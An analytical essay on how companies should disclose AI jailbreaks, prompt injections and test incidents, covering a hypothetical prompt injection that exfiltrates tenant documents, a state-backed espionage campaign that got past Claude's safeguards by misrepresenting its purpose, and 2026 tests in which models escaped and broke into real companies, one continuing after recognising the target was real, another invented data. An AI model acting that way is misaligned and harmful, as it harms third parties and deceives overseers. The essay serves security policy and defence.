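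People seem to respond better when the company leaves them little to do. In a survey by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, 62% of people who had received a breach notice said they accepted an offer of free credit monitoring (Ablon and colleagues, 2016). Survey answers aren't directly comparable with what researchers observe on people's computers, and the breaches differed too. But it makes sense that more people would accept a service than would remember to change a password.

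The case for notifying everyone is that companies don't always know who is affected and have a reason to underestimate the number. If the logs are incomplete, a notice sent only to the people they identify will miss some victims. A duty to notify may also push companies to improve their security, even if nobody reads the notices.

These arguments are strong for leaked data and prompt injections but weak for misuse jailbreaks. An email to every ChatGPT user about a biological jailbreak would reach over a billion people, almost none of whom could do anything about it.

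A company should write directly to anyone who might have been harmed or who can prevent harm. If its records are poor, it should notify too many people rather than too few. Business customers should be told about jailbreaks that affect features they use. Other customers can read about jailbreaks on a public page.

### What a useful notice contains

Suppose a company called Tern sells an email assistant to 1,400 letting agencies. On the morning of 4 May a researcher reports a prompt injection. Tern confirms it, switches off the affected feature before noon, and searches its logs. By 6 May it knows that someone has used the flaw against nine agencies. Each agency is the controller of its tenants' data, so it needs enough detail to make its own report to the authority. Tern's message to one of the nine could read:

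> **An attacker took tenant documents from your mailbox. Please act today.** Between 20 April and 4 May, the attacker used hidden instructions in emails to make the Tern assistant send the documents to an outside address. Our logs show 31 documents about 24 tenants, including passport scans and bank statements. The attached list names each one. Our logs for 20 and 21 April are incomplete, so there may be others. On 4 May we stopped the assistant from sending attachments, and it won't send them again until an outside tester has checked our repair. Until then, please attach files by hand. Everything else works as usual. Please check the list against your records today. You will probably have to tell your data-protection authority by 9 May, 72 hours after this message, and the attached summary contains the figures it will ask for. The tenants on the list should also hear from you directly. We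 have attached a draft letter that warns them about fake messages from banks and explains how to replace a passport. We will write again on 8 May, even if we have found nothing new. Until then, you can reach our security team at any hour on the number below.

The message leaves out the wording of the hidden instructions, which the agency doesn't need and which might still work on another company's assistant. It also describes the gap in the logs, so that the agency doesn't assure a tenant that a document is safe when nobody knows whether it is.

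The other 1,391 agencies need only a few lines. Tern should tell them that it has switched off attachments because of a security flaw, and when it expects to restore them. It should also say that it found no sign of the attack in their accounts, but that two days of its logs are incomplete. The agencies should get the security team's number in case they find a sent message that nobody remembers writing.

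## What to tell the public, and when it helps attackers

A company can privately warn the customers who need to know, but attackers can also read its public statements. Researchers have argued since the early 2000s about when openness makes people safer, at first about ordinary software.

### When openness helps security

Security specialists like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", while a slogan from the Second World War warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each is right. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, considered two effects. Disclosure can help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed. It can also help defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Combining the two effects gives four cases:

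| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain, such as a street map | Open source, such as code that anyone can check and improve |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military, such as the location of a minefield | Information sharing, such as banks telling each other how a new fraud works |

The full method of an unfixed jailbreak falls under information sharing. Other developers need it to test their own models, but attackers could use it immediately, so it should go only to people the developer trusts. The news that a jailbreak existed and no longer works helps attackers much less. In a 2004 response to Swire's article, David Byrden complained that people often argue as if disclosure meant revealing "every last detail", which he called an unhelpful oversimplification.

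Swire also explained why secrecy works better for armies than for software companies. A hidden defence is most effective against the first attack and loses its value if attackers can keep probing and learn from each failure. Hackers can usually probe software easily and repeatedly. In *Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list exchange with Swire, Aitel (2004) argued that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they can't if the program runs on someone else's system and they don't have continuous access.

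Attackers reach a commercial AI model on a system they don't control, and the developer can ban an account that keeps trying to get past the safeguards. But a banned attacker can often open another account, or practise on a freely downloadable model that nobody monitors. It's also hard to know how much attackers learn from each attempt. According to the security blog Shostack + Friends, it's harder than Swire allowed, and defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions.

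### Why flaws in AI may favour attackers

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics used arguments from software security to reply that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides of the disclosure debate relied too heavily on the example of software. In their account, publication helps attackers who can use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, a good solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

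Software flaws do well on the last two conditions. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Other flaws can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch.

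They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about research that helps people build harmful systems, so the conclusion doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks. A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards for everyone at once, much as a company can repair its own website. Four questions help show how similar jailbreaks are to ordinary software flaws.

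### Whether a fix lasts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, while Google says such problems take long-term work. Events in 2026 suggest that both are partly right. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique almost completely within eighteen days of the Fable 5 shutdown, but AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing. A developer can apparently block a particular method in days or weeks, but there are still others to block.

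Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that jailbreaks succeed partly because of how models represent text internally, and not only because safety training missed some unusual requests. If so, a new filter blocks a method without fixing the underlying weakness. Someone who reads about the blocked method may be able to adapt it, which makes publishing it riskier than publishing a software flaw that a patch has removed.

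Attackers can compare downloaded software before and after a patch to find out what the company repaired, but they can't download a hosted model's classifier, which runs on the developer's servers. They may notice that a trick has stopped working, but only if they already knew it. The developer can therefore repair the safeguards first and decide afterwards what to publish.

### Whether the method works on other models

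A jailbreak can work on models that different companies built separately, whereas a flaw in a video player normally affects only products that use the same code. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which a jailbreak developed against a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 also worked on a model more than 500 times smaller. It also cites earlier studies in which jailbreaks developed on open models worked on closed commercial ones.

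Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over from one model to another if it works strongly on the first and if the two models represent text in similar ways. They could also increase that similarity by training one model on the other's answers to harmless questions. This is a problem for a company that relies on banning suspicious accounts, because an attacker could collect those answers without making any suspicious requests.

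Many jailbreaks that work on one model fail on others. FAR.AI, for instance, used its toolkit to test four models and found universal jailbreaks in only two. A developer with strong safeguards should therefore be especially careful about publishing a method it has blocked, since the method may still work on a competitor's less protected model.

Defenders may be able to use the same effect. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* investigates whether a small, cheap model could screen requests before they reach the main model. If a jailbreak also works on the small model, its answer could reveal the attempt.

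### How likely attackers are to find it anyway

Publishing a method does little harm if every attacker already has it. Swire compared this assumption with the strongest version of the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that share prices already reflect all information, including secrets. Few economists believe that version. It is also too strong to claim that every attacker knows every flaw, though some attackers do know some of them.

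How much it helps to keep a jailbreak secret depends on the model. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak is very cheap to find for Grok 4.5 and far more expensive for Fable 5. Keeping a Grok 4.5 jailbreak secret protects almost nobody, because anyone with a little money can find another. Secrecy might stop a small-time criminal from jailbreaking Fable 5, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford the search.

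Shevlane and Dafoe advise against considering only the most capable attackers. They describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use a published method but not to discover it. This zone is small for many scientific results, because using the result takes nearly as much expertise as producing it. It can be very large for a jailbreak, because a beginner can copy in seconds a prompt that an expert may have spent hours developing. The beginner still has to understand and carry out whatever the model explains.

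They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasons this way, one of them will publish the method even though they would all have preferred to keep it secret. They suggest asking what policy the whole field should follow.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of flaws in ordinary software, compared with more limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. It also raised the risk of a first attack.

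### Whether a warning lets anyone protect themselves

Swire concluded that public disclosure is most useful when many outsiders have to act, nobody can order them to, and there is no way to reach them without also telling attackers. This describes users of downloaded software quite well, but mostly not users of a hosted model, because the developer can repair the safeguards without their help.

Public warnings are more useful for prompt injections than for misuse jailbreaks, because users can take precautions against prompt injections, while the likely victims of a misuse jailbreak usually can't protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that letting users "decide for themselves" sounds less empowering when they have no good options.

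Before a fix exists, a public warning about a misuse jailbreak mainly puts pressure on the developer. That helps if the developer is slow to act, but does very little if its engineers are already working urgently on a fix.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. They illustrate how the answers to the four questions combine, and don't estimate any real risk.

Suppose that attackers use a secret jailbreak successfully once a day, and that the developer takes 30 days to fix it. Harm under secrecy is the number of attacks per day multiplied by the days until the fix, which gives 30. Publication attracts more attackers, but it also hurries the developer and lets some potential victims protect themselves. If there are *b* attacks a day for *d* days, and warned people avoid a share *s* of them, the harm is:

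harm after publication = *b* × *d* × (1 − *s*)

The last column of the table adds a second company's model, which is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Its developer takes 30 days to fix it regardless of what anyone publishes, and the attack rate and avoided share are the same as for the first model.

| Choice | Attacks a day | Days to fix | Share avoided | Harm, one model | Harm, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
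| Keep it secret | 1 | 30 | 0% | 30 | 60 |
| Publish the method | 10 | 5 | 20% | 40 | 280 |
| Publish the method, with better protection | 10 | 5 | 50% | 25 | 175 |
| Announce only that a jailbreak exists | 1.2 | 15 | 20% | 14.4 | 43.2 |

With one model, publishing the method is better than secrecy if warned people avoid more than 40% of the attacks. Few warnings about misuse could achieve that, because the victims don't know they are the ones at risk. A very fast repair could also justify publication, but if people avoid only a fifth of the attacks, the developer would have to finish it in less than 3.75 days.

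Announcing only that the jailbreak exists causes the least harm of the four choices, with one model or two, but this result depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the news barely helps attackers. Project Zero assumed the same when it introduced its early notices, but the assumption is less safe now that AI agents can find a flaw from a hint. In the example, the announcement is no better than secrecy if attacks rise to 2.5 a day.

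The other assumption is that the announcement halves the repair time. The patching studies found that publicity makes software companies move faster, but a developer already working as fast as it can won't speed up. If the repair still takes 30 days, the harm with an announcement is 28.8, hardly better than with secrecy. If the victims also can't protect themselves, the harm rises to 36, and secrecy would have been safer.

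If the developer fixes the jailbreak in five days without telling the public, the harm is only 5, less than anything in the table. The developer can then announce what happened, when the news is far less useful to attackers. An early announcement makes more sense as a threat against developers that don't respond.

### When other models remain unfixed

With half the attacks avoided, publishing the method was slightly better than secrecy for one model, but for two it is almost three times as bad. The first developer's quick repair now makes little difference, because attackers can spend the next 25 days using the method on the other company's model.

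The usual advice to publish after a fix has this problem too. Suppose the first developer repairs its model privately in five days, then publishes the method. Each model suffers 5 attacks in those five days. The other model then suffers 200 more over the remaining 25 days, even if warned people avoid a fifth of the attempts. That makes 210 attacks, all but 10 of them after the first developer had finished its repair and might reasonably have thought publication was safe.

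If the first developer waits until both models are safe, the total is 35 days. If it warns the second developer on the first day and both take five days to fix their models, the total is 10 days. Sharing the method privately therefore reduces the total more than any choice about what to tell the public.

Someone has to set a limit on the wait, though, because otherwise a careless developer could keep a method secret for years by never fixing its model. The first developer could announce that it has fixed a jailbreak and that other models may be affected, without describing the method. Waiting may be pointless for freely downloadable models. Nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, and a skilled attacker can remove a model's safeguards altogether, so a published jailbreak adds less to the danger.

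### The espionage campaign of 2025

In real disclosures, companies have incomplete information about the attack, so they rarely have a figure as precise as an attack rate. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group got past the model's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

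Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after detecting the campaign.

It made sense to tell the victims before the public, because the victims could search their systems and shut the intruders out. A public announcement in September might have alerted the hackers that Anthropic was watching before it had found all their accounts. In November, Anthropic told the public how the operation had been organised and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It also disclosed that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, which had made the hackers' work harder.

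Many security specialists thought the report contained too little they could use. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report had no "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses or suspicious files that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems.

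Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but also asked for prompts, code samples and examples of where the model had failed, so that defenders could learn from them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Anthropic didn't want to make the indicators public.

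The critics asked for two kinds of detail with different risks. The prompts could have helped other people repeat the jailbreak, so Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them. An internet address used in the attack wouldn't help anyone get past Claude's safeguards. Publishing it might have prompted the hackers to switch addresses, but two months later they had probably done so anyway, and a company could still have searched its past records for the old one. A medium-sized chemical manufacturer is the sort of target the group chose, and it is unlikely to have an information-sharing agreement with an AI developer.

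Some of the information critics wanted may have taken longer to establish. SC Media pointed out that victims may need to finish their own investigations before making statements, and that governments coordinate carefully before publicly blaming another country. Anthropic could also see only what the hackers did through Claude. Even so, it could have said in the report that indicators existed and how defenders could ask for them.

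Publicity may also have suited the attackers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones. She suggested they might have wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message. This is speculation and would be a poor reason not to inform victims, but a company can avoid making an attack sound more impressive than it was.

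### The break-ins during Irregular's tests

The incidents that four companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 were test failures, not jailbreaks, because nobody tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards. The security firm Irregular was testing how well models could hack fictional companies, and the test machines had internet access they weren't supposed to have. Some models found real companies online and broke into them. The case is useful here because the four companies learned of essentially the same problem at about the same time and made different decisions about telling the public.

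On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the earliest in April. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact all three victims. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

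Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July.

| Company | When it knew | When the public learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Company's own report |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | Company's own report |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | Company's announcement |
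| Google | Late July | 18 September | Press report, which Google confirmed |

Google contacted the three companies that its Gemini model broke into but judged that it didn't have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google may have been right about the law. Merken and Scarcella explain that a US developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to announce it.

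Secrecy had little security value by then. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes Irregular as saying it had resolved all known problems on its side weeks earlier. Gemini had guessed passwords and used publicly exposed login details, so there was no new hacking method to keep secret. Google could have published in August without naming the victims, and this would not have helped attackers.

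Disclosure can also alert more defenders to a problem, a benefit that Swire's model includes. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, where it found break-ins that at least two of the victims had missed. A company deciding whether to publish would find this benefit hard to predict, because the people who benefit may not yet know they have a problem.

Publishing separately also made the events harder to understand. Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would show how capable AI has become, while one badly configured test is a problem of managing a supplier. For seven weeks, readers could easily have mistaken the single bad test for four separate losses of control. Irregular could have corrected that impression earlier, but *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that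 on 7 August the firm declined to say whether other clients had been affected. By its own account, it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it already knew of Google's incidents. It may have owed its client confidentiality, but a contract could require a testing firm to publish the number of affected clients without naming them.

The accounts also varied in how much they revealed. Anthropic described each break-in, including one in which its model uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and one in which a model kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. It also listed several ways in which its incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's. Irregular's spokesperson said the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action". Martin noticed that this did not fit well with Anthropic's account of the "extensive lengths" its model had gone to, a mismatch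 readers could spot only because Anthropic had published the details.

### Whether honesty pays

Companies will disclose more readily if admitting a problem hurts them less than being found out. The events of 2026 offer only weak evidence that it does, because Meta announced its own incident and didn't get noticeably more favorable coverage than Google, which waited for the press. Reuters' headline was *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Sabin's was "Google's AI hacked three companies in testing". CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* presented Meta's announcement as the third such case in recent weeks.

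Google's delay did attract press coverage of its own, and reporters pointed out that it had gone last. Uber's concealment of the 2016 theft of its data had far worse consequences, but it also involved deceiving a federal agency. Neither case shows what would have happened if the company had disclosed at once.

Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic published the most detailed accounts of that summer's break-ins, and by December both faced possible EU investigations. OpenAI was also defending California's lawsuit, which relies partly on the difference between the incidents it had disclosed and those it had admitted to investigators. The incidents were serious enough to attract regulators anyway, and regulators are entitled to question a company that reports one. But a lawyer at a third company might still see these events and advise saying as little as possible.

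That advice would make commercial sense if silence had a lower expected cost than disclosure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that admitting a problem costs a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, while exposure by someone else costs $30 million. The expected cost of silence is $30 million multiplied by the chance of exposure, so silence is cheaper whenever that chance is below one in three. Governments can make disclosure the cheaper choice by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly, punishing concealment more heavily, or making exposure more likely.

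Lower penalties for companies that report jailbreaks shouldn't mean immunity. A company that sold a model with safeguards it knew were broken should answer for the harm, even if it reported the problem itself. But it should face a larger penalty if it hid the problem. A regulator also shouldn't treat a longer published list of fixed jailbreaks as proof of weaker safeguards, because the company may have looked harder for them.

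Companies can also use security as an excuse for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up to his 2004 article, separates a company's security reasons for secrecy from its competitive ones. A developer that refuses to publish a working jailbreak prompt has an obvious security reason. If it also refuses to say how many serious jailbreaks it fixed last year, the reason is more likely to be competitive, since attackers can do very little with that number.

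Exposure was fairly likely in the Irregular case because a testing firm, four developers and several victims all knew part of the story. A jailbreak reported under an NDA, however, may be known only to the developer and one researcher. On the figures above, that developer would save money by saying nothing, unless the researcher were free to disclose that the jailbreak existed.
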